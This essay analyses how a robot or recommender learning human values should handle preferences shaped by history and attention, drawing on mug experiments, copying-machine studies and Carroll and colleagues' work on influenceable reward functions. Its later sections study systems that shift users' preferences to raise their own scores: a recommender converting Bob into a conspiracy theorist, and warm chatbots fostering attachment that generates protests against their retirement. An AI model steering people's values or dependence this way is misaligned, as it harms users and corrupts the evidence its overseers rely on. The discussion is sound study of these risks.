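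Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy everyday objects in a simulated home under three conditions. The table shows average ratings of burden from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| Burden | People decide what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
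| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Because the robot asked questions, people didn't have to guess what it needed to know. When it asked during the task, they also didn't have to remember that information until later. Overall workload hardly changed. There was only weak evidence that questions during tidying interrupted people more (p = 0.096 across the three conditions), and 11 of the 18 participants liked being asked during tidying best. One participant said they would not have thought to mention what an object was for or where it usually stayed. Owners of keepsakes may also need to be asked.

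However, participants had to imagine that the objects belonged to them. Hu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the system learned accurate facts. The study therefore shows that people may accept such questions, but not that their answers capture what an object means to them.

Hu and colleagues count emotional value as part of what a robot should know about personal objects. They credit this point to *Learning what you hold* (2026), in which Maoliang Yin and colleagues propose a way for robots to register and recognise objects that people hold. But when Hu and colleagues define the knowledge their own system should acquire, their examples are ownership, usual uses and usual storage places.

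A robot must also be able to use the answers. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested simulated robots on objects with a personal meaning, such as a graduation gift from a grandmother. The robots first received full instructions, then later had to do the same tasks from shorter requests that relied on what they had learned. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they succeeded on 95.0% of tasks with full instructions, 85.1% when they needed one memory and 63.9% when they needed two. The decoys always looked different from the right object, so the test didn't include anything as hard as telling apart two identical mugs.

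Asking the owner about the grandmother also draws attention to her, which probably makes the owner more likely to keep the mug that morning. On the second view, this makes the choice better evidence, because it reflects more of what the owner cares about. Someone who thinks people construct their preferences when questioned could reply that the question helped create the preference.

### Inferring a value from other values

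A robot can't ask about everything. In some cases it can work out one value from others, as de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom without ever seeing them run from one, because we know they value their health. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine will help will value being vaccinated. If a learner recorded only that the person chose the vaccine, it might conclude that they enjoy injections. In general, the value of an outcome o is

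V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself, and each impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of another outcome. For example, if catching the flu has a value of −10, avoiding it has a value of 0, and the person believes the vaccine reduces the risk from 10% to 4%, its impact is 0.06 × 10 = 0.6.

This structure can help a learner distinguish a value from a lapse of attention. de Font-Reaulx imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may think the can contains tuna. If the learner knows that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. Similarly, if the mug's owner has kept all of the grandmother's letters and teapots, the robot has reason to think that giving up the grandmother's mug on the way to the station was an oversight. This inference assumes that the owner's values fit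 together and that the owner usually acts on them. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The formula is less helpful in predicting that the mug matters at all. If Fletcher is right that keepsakes matter for more than the comfort they bring, the owner gives the mug some value of its own. That value is the term r(o), which is an input to the formula. The robot could guess it from the owner's other keepsakes, but that guess would rely on their having histories similar to the mug's rather than on the mug's effects.

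### What would count against each view

The four views need different kinds of evidence, and each makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| View | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| History is a missing part of the state | Records, or the owner's own account, of who gave, made or used each object | Careful choices still depend on the past in ways that no short summary captures |
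| Limited attention distorts a stable value | Choices with varied time and order, along with gaze or response times | Choices still change with order or wording when people have enough time and all the relevant facts |
| Context changes how much each feature counts | Questions about one feature at a time in several contexts | The learner has to relearn how people trade features against each other in every new context |
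| Attention is part of the value | Interviews about what people look for, checked against recent occasions | People gladly stop paying attention once a robot secures the benefits, or fail to notice what they say they look for |

The tests of the first and third views work only if designers fix the list of features, including history, in advance. A result may also apply to only some values. For example, people's ratings of chatbot answers could keep changing with the wording while the owner's choice of mug stays the same.

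The second and fourth views are especially hard to tell apart by observing choices, because under both, an owner who thinks about the grandmother is more likely to keep her mug. An interviewer could ask whether the owner would still want to think about her over Sunday tea if the robot guaranteed never to discard the wrong mug. In the second view's model, attention matters only because it makes choices more accurate, so the guarantee would remove the reason for it. If the owner would still want to think about her, the model has left out something they value.

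## Is the dependence part of the value or a mistake about it?

Even if the robot's designers learn exactly why an owner keeps one white mug over its twin, they still have to decide whether the robot should respect that reason or correct for it, and they can't make that decision from the record of choices. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) describes a class of 76 students who each received a coffee mug for filling in a short questionnaire. When the experimenters then offered to swap the mug for a bar of Swiss chocolate, 89% of the students kept the mug, almost the same as the 90% rate at which the owner keeps the grandmother's gift.

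A higher reward for the gift and a default towards choosing it explain the owner's 90% rate of choosing the gift equally well. But a robot that serves only the reward will protect the gift if the first explanation is right and choose at random if the second is. The higher reward seems right for a grandmother's gift, while the default looks more plausible for a mug that someone has owned for a few minutes.

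### A machine that copies toys

Attachment to particular objects begins early. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuror's trick to offer children aged three to six a copy of something they owned. Thomas (2018) describes the procedure in *Does childhood toys carry the same value?*. Some children brought an attachment object, which they regularly slept with and had owned for at least a third of their lives, while the others brought a toy they liked. An experimenter put a green block into one of the two boxes of an apparent copying machine, turned some knobs, and opened both boxes to reveal two identical blocks. The children then decided whether to let the machine copy their own toy, and whether they wanted the original or the copy back.

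All the children with ordinary toys agreed to the copying, and almost two-thirds chose the copy. Of the 22 children with attachment objects, four refused to let the machine copy theirs, and only five of the other 18 chose the copy. Accounts of the refusals differ. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* puts the share who refused at a quarter, while Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, say that most of the attached children refused. In every account, though, these children preferred the original.

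The machine was a fake, so the children were choosing between two descriptions of one toy, and every child went home with the toy they had brought. Differences in look or smell therefore can't explain the result. The result must have come from what the children believed about the toy's past.

In a second study, six-year-olds thought a copy of a silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but often valued a goblet that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, so they did not simply distrust copies. The kind of history also matters. In later experiments that Gelman and Echelbarger review, children preferred a toy they had made to an identical one, but showed no such preference for a toy they had only handled. Three-year-olds preferred their own worn toy to a new version of it, but expected the researcher to prefer the new one.

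These studies show that beliefs about an object's history can cause people to value it, but not whether people are right to do so. Hood and Bloom call the preference a "bias" and compare it to a belief that invisible essences inhabit objects. If an owner keeps the mug because they think some physical trace of the grandmother remains in it, the preference may rest on an error. But an owner who doesn't believe this can still prefer the original because they believe, correctly, that the grandmother gave them this mug and not the other.

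We can tell these cases apart by checking whether washing an object lowers its value to the person. In another experiment, adults valued celebrities' possessions less if someone had sterilised them, as we would expect if people think contact leaves a trace. The mug's owner is happy for the robot to wash the gift, so their preference does not seem to depend on such a trace.

The strength of the preference also varies with culture. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes perfect copies. Participants judged what an original and its copy were worth, how much they would like to own each, and whether each belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged these answers into a score out of 100. Americans gave 79 to a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy and 29 to its copy.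 Indians gave them 60 and 49, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a dinosaur bone and a moon rock, the gap between original and copy did not differ significantly between the countries.

Indian participants may not have known or cared about Kennedy, so a replication with 609 people used a sweater from each participant's favourite living celebrity. This time Indians valued the original more than the copy, though the difference was smaller than among Americans. Neither group is necessarily mistaken, since a link to a person might permit extra concern for an object without requiring it. The results are also weak evidence about heirlooms, because the participants presumably had no personal tie to the celebrities.

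### Five minutes of ownership

The students had only a slight tie to their mugs, but it had a large effect on their choices. In another class, students started with the chocolate, and only 10% swapped it for a mug. In a third class, where students chose freely from the start, 56% took the mug. The log-odds of ending up with the mug were 2.09 for students who started with it, −2.20 for those who started with the chocolate, and 0.24 for those who chose freely. Compared with free choice, starting with the mug therefore added 1.85 to the log-odds, and starting with the chocolate subtracted 2.44.

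Kahneman and colleagues found the same reluctance to trade when they ran experimental markets. They first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens redeemable for cash. The students traded about as often as economic theory predicts, so they understood the rules and were willing to trade. The researchers then gave a mug worth $6 to every second student. If owning a mug doesn't affect its value to a person, students should trade about half of the 22 mugs, but they made only a fifth of the expected trades. The median seller asked more than twice what the median buyer would pay, and the gap did not close over four rounds.

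In the experiment where sellers valued a mug at $7.12 and choosers at $3.12, a third group, who had to buy the mug with their own money, valued it at $2.87. Since that is close to the choosers' figure, most of the gap between sellers and buyers comes from reluctance to give up a mug, and little from reluctance to spend money.

Economists have disputed what such prices measure. Franciosi and colleagues (1996) point out that one of the market experiments did not control for the effect of income, since a free mug makes its owner slightly richer. The comparison with choosers answers this objection, because choosers and sellers could go home with the same things. Another explanation is that people dislike bad deals. A student who knows that the mug costs $6 may refuse $4 for it without especially wanting it, so the selling price would overstate the mug's value to the student. This explanation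 fits the swaps between mugs and chocolate less well, because no prices were involved.

Researchers also disagree about whether people dread losing what they own or come to like it more. Studies of young children give some support to the idea that they like it more. When an experimenter told children as young as two that one of three identical objects was theirs, they tended to pick it as their favorite, even though nobody was threatening to take it away.

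Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects people's actual preferences rather than a mistake, because it persisted when students had real money at stake, saw the results of each round and had a chance to learn. This shows that the effect is stable, but errors can be stable too, as when two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them.

The mug experiments don't show that valuing an heirloom for its history is a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues accept that sentimental attachment could explain why people value things they have owned for a long time. They argue only that it can't explain a change in how much someone values a mug that happens as soon as they receive it.

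### Three tests

A learner needs a way to decide which of these preferences to respect. Three possible tests are whether the preference would survive full information, whether the person endorses it on reflection, and whether a real relationship warrants it. We can apply each test to the grandmother's mug, a mug that a student has owned for five minutes, and a teapot that someone wants only because they noticed it in an advertisement.

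The grandmother's mug normally passes the information test because the owner already knows the relevant facts, unless one of them is wrong, for example because a guest has swapped the mugs on their hooks. The student's mug seems to pass too, since the students could inspect the mugs, and seeing market prices round after round did not change what they asked for. Nobody in these experiments told them about the effect of ownership, so we don't know whether that information would have mattered. The teapot fails if the advertisement was misleading. Even if the advertisement was accurate, a fully informed buyer would also know about every other teapot, and might prefer one that nobody advertised.

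Endorsement depends on the person's view of their own preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes mistakes from changes in preference that a person identifies with, and proposes using people's preferences about their preferences as evidence. Most owners would endorse their attachment to a grandmother's gift. Some students might say that the mug is theirs now and they like it, while others might agree to swap. The buyer may well endorse wanting the teapot, especially if years of advertising have shaped their taste.

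This evidence would be useful even to economists who want to avoid overruling people's choices. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking one option above another only if people never choose the other when both are available. Under this criterion, the single hurried choice of the nearer mug leaves the gift and its twin unranked. If the owner later disowns that choice, a learner has a reason to set it aside. But a preference that changes with circumstances isn't necessarily a mistake. Thoma (2020) points out that economists usually represent people's interests by preferences that are stable and independent of context, but that avoiding paternalism doesn't in itself require this.

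The relationship test most sharply separates the grandmother's mug from the other two objects. Accounts of personal significance differ over what counts as a relationship, but years with a grandmother would qualify on most of them, and five minutes with a free mug or a glance at an advertisement would not. The teapot could pass later if the buyer uses it for twenty years.

| Case | Survives full information? | Endorsed on reflection? | Warranted by a relationship? |
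|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's mug | Yes, if the owner has the right mug | Usually | Yes |
| Mug owned for five minutes | Probably | Varies between people | No |
| Advertised teapot | Only if it also beats the unadvertised ones | Often | Not yet |

The tests can disagree about heirlooms too. An owner who is trying to care less about possessions might disown their attachment to the mug, although the relationship behind it was real. Another might know that a gift came from someone who never cared about them and still want to keep it. If the robot used only the relationship test, it would guard the first owner's mug against their wishes and throw out the second owner's gift.

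For a person's own belongings, then, the robot should usually go by whether the owner endorses the dependence, after correcting any false beliefs that matter. The relationship test is more useful when the robot can't ask, for example because the owner has dementia or is away.

The robot can also have reasons to leave an object alone that don't depend on the object's value. Gelman and Echelbarger report that young children object when somebody swaps two people's identical objects without permission. A student could likewise complain if a robot quietly swapped their new mug for another, even if they agreed the two were equally good.

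### Choosing an outlook

Asking people to reflect works best if they have a settled outlook. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) develop an economic theory in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When people evaluate a future outcome, they may consider both their current worldview and the one they expect to have by then. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight each receives.

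Suppose the mug's owner is thinking of becoming a minimalist, and values the mug, a gift, at 4 now but expects to value it at 0 after the change. If the owner puts three-quarters of the weight on the present outlook and the rest on the expected one, the mug is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. If the weights are reversed, it is worth 1. Suppose also that an empty space on the shelf is worth 2 on either outlook. The owner then keeps the mug in the first case and gives it away in the second, and could make either decision without a false belief or a lapse of attention.

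This makes the endorsement test harder to apply. The owner endorses the attachment today but would reject it after becoming a minimalist, and can approve of their own outlook at both times. An outlook might also be a way of coping. Someone who has lost nearly everything in a fire may decide that possessions don't matter and sincerely endorse that view, yet still be glad if a neighbour turns up with the mug. A robot would be wrong to conclude from the new outlook that the loss did them no harm.

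One advantage of the theory is that it allows for values that are neither mistakes nor fixed facts about a person. People do decide to care more about their families or less about their cars, usually without discovering that they had miscalculated. But if people can choose the outlook from which they value things, endorsing a preference doesn't show that they have good reason for it. The relationship test can only partly show whether they do, because a minimalist can admit that the grandmother's affection was real and still decide to live with fewer things.

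### Wanting to believe and wanting to belong

Some preferences would fail the information test even though people want to keep them. Armstrong, whose result with Mindermann separates a person's reward from the planner that acts on it, has discussed several preferences that don't fit this division neatly. One is that of a religious believer who wants to go on believing, flinches from sceptical arguments, and is sure that their deity would protect them from doubt. The believer says no if asked whether they want to doubt their deity, but may say yes if asked whether they want to learn the truth, so the wording of the question affects which wish a learner infers. If the faith is mistaken, full information would destroy a preference that the believer endorses.

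An heirloom can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a family has always said that a clock came over with the first ancestor to emigrate, and the owner would rather not have an expert look at it. The owner values the clock's history but also values being able to believe the family's story. A robot that reads the maker's date inside the case could correct the belief, but the owner has some reason to prefer that it didn't.

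Armstrong is more optimistic about preferences that come from belonging to a group. People often profess beliefs and tastes because their group expects it. Armstrong argues that once a learner has identified the desire to belong, it can treat these preferences as means to that end. Someone who wears a team's scarf only to fit in with colleagues would be just as happy with another way of fitting in, so a learner shouldn't infer that they love football.

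The argument is less convincing when belonging partly involves caring about certain things. A grandson who keeps the family clock wound only to please his cousins has kept his place at dinner, but he doesn't share what the family cares about. If he wants to be a relative who really does care, no substitute for caring will satisfy him. This is Edelman's distinction between instrumental and constitutive policies, and one could look for it by asking whether he would still wind the clock if his cousins never found out.

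Armstrong also mentions personal identity. People want good experiences to happen to them, or to some particular person, and not just to occur somewhere. Attachments to heirlooms are similar, since the owner wants to keep the mug that their own grandmother gave them. It would be odd to call such an attachment a mistake merely because it refers to a particular person, because a parent's wish for their own child to recover would then be a mistake too.

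### What the four views imply

Adding history to the state lets a robot represent all these cases but doesn't justify any of them. A feature for "already owns this" would predict the choices of Knetsch's students very well, but designers would still need to decide which parts of a person's history should count towards the reward and which should only help to predict behaviour. Receiving a mug doesn't immediately make anyone better at using it, so Stigler and Becker's version, in which past consumption builds up a stock of skill, doesn't explain the students' choices at all, as Kahneman and colleagues note.

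The teapot is the easiest case for the view that limited attention distorts a stable value, because the learner should subtract the default that the advertisement adds. The students' mugs are harder. The learner could take the log-odds of 0.24 from the free choice as the true difference and treat the effects of ownership as defaults, but there is no sign that students paid less attention to a mug once they owned it. Under Xing's definition, the answer depends on the criterion that the principal wants applied, so somebody has to specify whether ownership counts. The same applies to the grandmother. If the criterion covers only how well a mug holds tea, the learner will treat the owner's attachment as an error and remove it.

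If context changes how much each feature counts, ownership can be part of the context. This describes the students quite well, since the mug itself hadn't changed but parting with it mattered more. But only some contexts give people a reason to weigh features differently. A hot stove is a good reason to care more about distance, while the smell of chocolate is no reason for William to forget his manners. Defenders of this view have to say whether ownership is more like the stove or the chocolate. Calibrated features alone can't settle this, because a network can learn either pattern equally well.

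Edelman's view gives the clearest answers in the three main cases. The owner makes a practice of remembering the grandmother. The students had no such practice with a mug they had just received, and an advertiser, not the buyer, decided that the buyer should look at the teapot. The view is harder to apply to people whose attention others have trained over many years. The believer who looks away from sceptical arguments may see this as part of a faithful life, and a collector may sincerely love looking for the brands that advertisers taught them to notice. Both might pass Edelman's tests. Edelman would then have to either accept these practices as values or add a condition about how people came to have them.

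## What happens when the system can change a person's attention and history?

How a person came to pay attention to something matters most when the learner influenced the process. A household robot affects which objects its owner sees and which memories come up in conversation. If it stores those conversations, it later learns from a history that it helped create. It could accurately measure the owner's attachment to the grandmother's mug without detecting that its own questions had produced much of that attachment.

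Suppose that keeping the mug is worth 1 to an owner who seldom thinks about it. The robot could spend a few evenings prompting the owner to reminisce about the grandmother. The owner would lose sleep, a loss of 0.5, but keeping the mug would become worth 3. The later self would value this outcome at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, compared with 1 if the robot had kept quiet. The earlier self, to whom the mug is still worth 1, would value it at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 1. More data would not settle whether the robot should prompt the owner, because the robot already knows how both selves value the mug.

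### Reward functions that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time, which has a single reward function. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Most of the objectives they compare score a whole history by a sum of the form

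U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

so the designer has to choose which θ to use at each step t.

In one example, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob's reward is 10 when the system does nothing and −100 when it shows him conspiracy content. Once the content has changed him, seeing more of it gives him 100 and doing nothing gives him −100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations at each step, showing him conspiracy content for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing for three steps scores 30. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert Bob, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

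Planning further ahead can strengthen the incentive. If the mug were worth 1 a year before the reminiscing and 3 a year after it, the extra 2 a year would make up for even a one-time loss of 10 after five years. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. They prove that if the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises moment-by-moment reward will bring the change about once it plans far enough ahead. Planning just one step ahead isn't safe either, because it can favour clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust only later.

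Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies each of them to the mug.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Prompt | Keep quiet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The owner's at each moment | 2.5 | 1 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The owner's at the end | 2.5 | 1 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The owner's at the start | 0.5 | 1 | Can lock in old values |
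| Natural shifts | Those the owner would have had without the system | 0.5 | 1 | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time | The owner's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Forbidden | 1 | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The owner's now, one step ahead | −0.5 | 0 | Less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One that designers pick as correct | 0.5 or 2.5 | 1 or 3 | Designers must know which is correct |
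| ParetoUD | Every one the owner could come to have | 0.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 3 | Often permits only inaction |

The 3 in the last two rows comes from applying the later self's standard to both courses of action. By that standard, an owner who never reminisced would still have kept a mug worth 3, and would have slept better. The rise from 1 to 2.5 comes entirely from switching standards halfway. On these numbers, both selves would prefer that the robot had kept quiet, but the real-time and final objectives favour prompting.

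The later self might reply that caring about the mug has value in itself, beyond having the mug on the shelf. This is a preference about being influenced, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge their model can express only indirectly.

They argue that developers already use some of these objectives without choosing them. Maximising a recommender's clicks over time is close to using the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles using the final objective, because the judges rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them. Learning a reward model once and then optimising against it over long conversations is close to using the initial objective.

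The initial objective can be unsafe even though it gives no credit for changing the person's standards. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. The objective can also push people away from their starting values. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The initial objective favours making him a poet and keeping him one, however unhappy he becomes.

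No formula of this kind could get every case right. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but who would be glad of the nudges once she was exercising. The numbers in her case are exactly the same as in Bob's. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, so the numbers leave out whatever distinguishes the two cases.

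### What experiments have measured

There is good evidence that platforms affect people, but less evidence that recommendations change what people value. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions that users expressed. In another experiment, researchers assigned people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those people followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This shows the effect of Facebook as a whole, including friends' posts and time spent on it, rather than the effect of the recommender alone. Kanwal and Tran also write that YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, which is plausible, but they give no evidence for it.

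The way a designer asks for preferences also affects the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people to choose the way a particular preference model assumes they do led to more accurate reward functions in every version tested. The training was meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. A learner that can train the people who judge it could also teach them to approve of it, though the experiments don't show this.

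*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about attachment, from two randomised trials with 3,534 people in Britain. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

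At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. People's sense that the AI understood them declined. The warmer versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

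These results count against treating a person's later desire for something as proof that acquiring the desire was good. In the mug case, the rise from 1 to 3 might reflect a deeper appreciation of the grandmother's gift, or only a stronger reluctance to part with it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that AI built for immediate appeal may create a self-reinforcing cycle of demand. This is still a conjecture, because much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. In the trial, giving the model access to a participant's earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

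### Attachment to one particular chatbot

Some people value a particular chatbot much as the owner values the grandmother's mug, and don't accept a replacement. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that users felt their companion no longer had the same identity, and that this perception predicted mourning and valuing the "new" companion less than the "original".

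*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas's team compared 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two chatbot updates. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the Replika change, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. The researchers analyzed the posts' wording and made no clinical assessments, and people who post on such forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users are.

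OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, after users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of their posts. In about 27%, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they said their work depended on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, Lai also found that posts describing the change as forced were more likely to demand rights, but no more likely to express grief. So some of the protest was about losing a choice, which users could object to without being attached to the model.

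OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone. Many of the remaining users did not see those models as equivalent. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) studied 61,846 #Keep4o posts and concluded that a newer version may not replace what people had built up through long use. One user in Lai's sample, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

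These posts can't show whether users were attached to their shared past with GPT-4o or to its style. The children in Hood and Bloom's study chose between a toy and a supposedly perfect copy, but GPT-5 behaved differently from GPT-4o, and users complained that it was colder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to offer users a model that behaved exactly like GPT-4o and tell only some of them that it was a new model.

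GPT-4o's retirement also raises a problem for a developer who learns from users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its removal. If the developer counts their protests as evidence of the model's value, it is relying on evidence that the model helped to produce. This could happen without the model intending it, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o intended it.

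### Four responses and their costs

One response is to freeze the owner's values as they were before the robot arrived. The robot then compares 0.5 with 1 and keeps quiet. But suppose an aunt visits, and her stories make the owner treasure the mug. The frozen robot still values it at 1. Li and colleagues describe this as ranking by a reward the user no longer holds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests following legitimate changes, such as those that come from well-formed judgement, and ignoring others. The learner then has to find out what caused each change. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people construct preferences from their memories, social context and identity. If so, there may be no settled starting value to freeze.

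Another response is to require the agreement of both the earlier and the later self, which is roughly what ParetoUD does. It considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (the "UD" in its name), meaning at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these, it picks a policy that no other can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. If the owner enjoyed the reminiscing, so that it added 0.2 instead of subtracting 0.5, acting would score 1.2 against 1 for inaction under the earlier self's reward function, and 3.2 against 3 under the later self's, so the robot could go ahead. The drawback is that any one of the possible reward functions can rule out a policy. Diana's trainer could never nudge her, and a therapist who followed the rule could not challenge a patient who preferred to be left alone.

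Kanwal and Tran consider ParetoUD too cautious and propose several limits instead. At the end, the person should endorse the course of events. The system should not make their factual beliefs less accurate, and their preferences should not drift too far from a baseline, such as how they would develop with minimal intervention or with a human tutor. The endorsement rule by itself would permit any manipulation that led the person to endorse the course of events, so preventing manipulation depends largely on the other limits.

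The limit on drift penalises a change in preferences for lasting, even if the change was good, because Kanwal and Tran add up the gap between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step. If the mug is worth 2 more to the person than it would otherwise have been, and the robot checks once a month, a total allowance of 20 runs out after ten months.

Limiting the system to what the owner asks for is easier to apply. A robot asked to clear the shelf would clear it, and would bring up the grandmother only if it needed to know which mug to keep. This protects the owner from a robot that tries to steer them, but people often can't ask for something they don't yet know they would value. Requests can also conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her fast food. A rule of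 doing what she asks doesn't determine which request the assistant should obey.

The remaining response is to judge influence by whether it builds a real relationship. Suppose the robot passes on true stories from the aunt, and the owner starts to ring her on Sundays. On Lovett and Riedener's account, more of the grandmother's affection then reaches the owner's life, which gives the owner more reason to care about the mug. If the robot instead praised the supermarket mug every evening until the owner couldn't bear to lose it, the numbers in Carroll and colleagues' model could be the same, but they wouldn't reflect any such relationship. By looking at the relationship, we can therefore distinguish cases that the model treats alike. Telling only true stories isn't enough, because a robot could choose them to make the owner cling to everything on the shelf.

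Chatbots make it hard to decide which relationships should count. De Freitas thinks that attachment to an AI can bring benefits, such as a sense of security, but also leaves people vulnerable to decisions by the company that runs it. China has written a version of the relationship test into law. Rules in force since July 15, 2026 forbid AI services from inducing emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, according to *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer") by 姜 (2026). On the same day, at least two major platforms removed user-created companions.

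One of those users, who runs a hotpot restaurant and works until nearly one in the morning, used to message her companion after each shift. She decided not to move her chat records elsewhere. Others who made the same choice said a companion would no longer be the same after the move. A rule against cultivating dependence may be right for new users and still harm people who are already attached if a company applies it overnight. Developers can avoid tuning a model to create attachment and also give existing users notice, time, and a way to take their records with them.

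### How the four views treat the reminiscing

If history belongs in the state, the evenings of reminiscing are new events that raise the mug's reward from 1 to 3, and a robot that plans with this reward has an incentive to cause them. Carroll and colleagues prove that when the state includes the full history, a single fixed reward can express whichever objective designers have chosen. The first view therefore gives no reason to prefer any one of the eight objectives.

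If limited attention distorts a stable value, the mug may have been worth 3 all along to an owner who wasn't thinking about it. Prompting then helps only if it prevents a mistake. Wrongly discarding the mug loses 3 and the evenings of prompting lose 0.5, so prompting is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of discarding the mug by more than one in six. But prompting might instead add a default, a push towards whatever the robot has just mentioned. If the owner's attachment fades a few weeks after the robot stops prompting, that would be some evidence for a default.

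If context changes how much each feature counts, the reminiscing makes the link to the grandmother count for more without changing the owner's underlying preference. A learner that checks only for changes in that preference would detect no influence. This is a serious gap because a robot can change the context. It can make distance from the stove matter less by switching the stove off, or by distracting the person until they forget that it's on. Designers would have to specify which changes of context are acceptable.

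On Edelman's view, the robot is intervening in something the owner may value for its own sake. An owner who already has a practice of remembering the grandmother might welcome a reminder on a busy Sunday, and wouldn't count the time as a loss of 0.5. But the same owner wouldn't let a clone do the remembering, and a robot that supplied every story on schedule could gradually replace the owner's own attention, which made the practice theirs. If the owner had no such practice, the robot would be trying to start one. It could describe the idea and let the owner decide. That would respect the owner's earlier self, but the owner might say no and never find out what the evenings would have been like.
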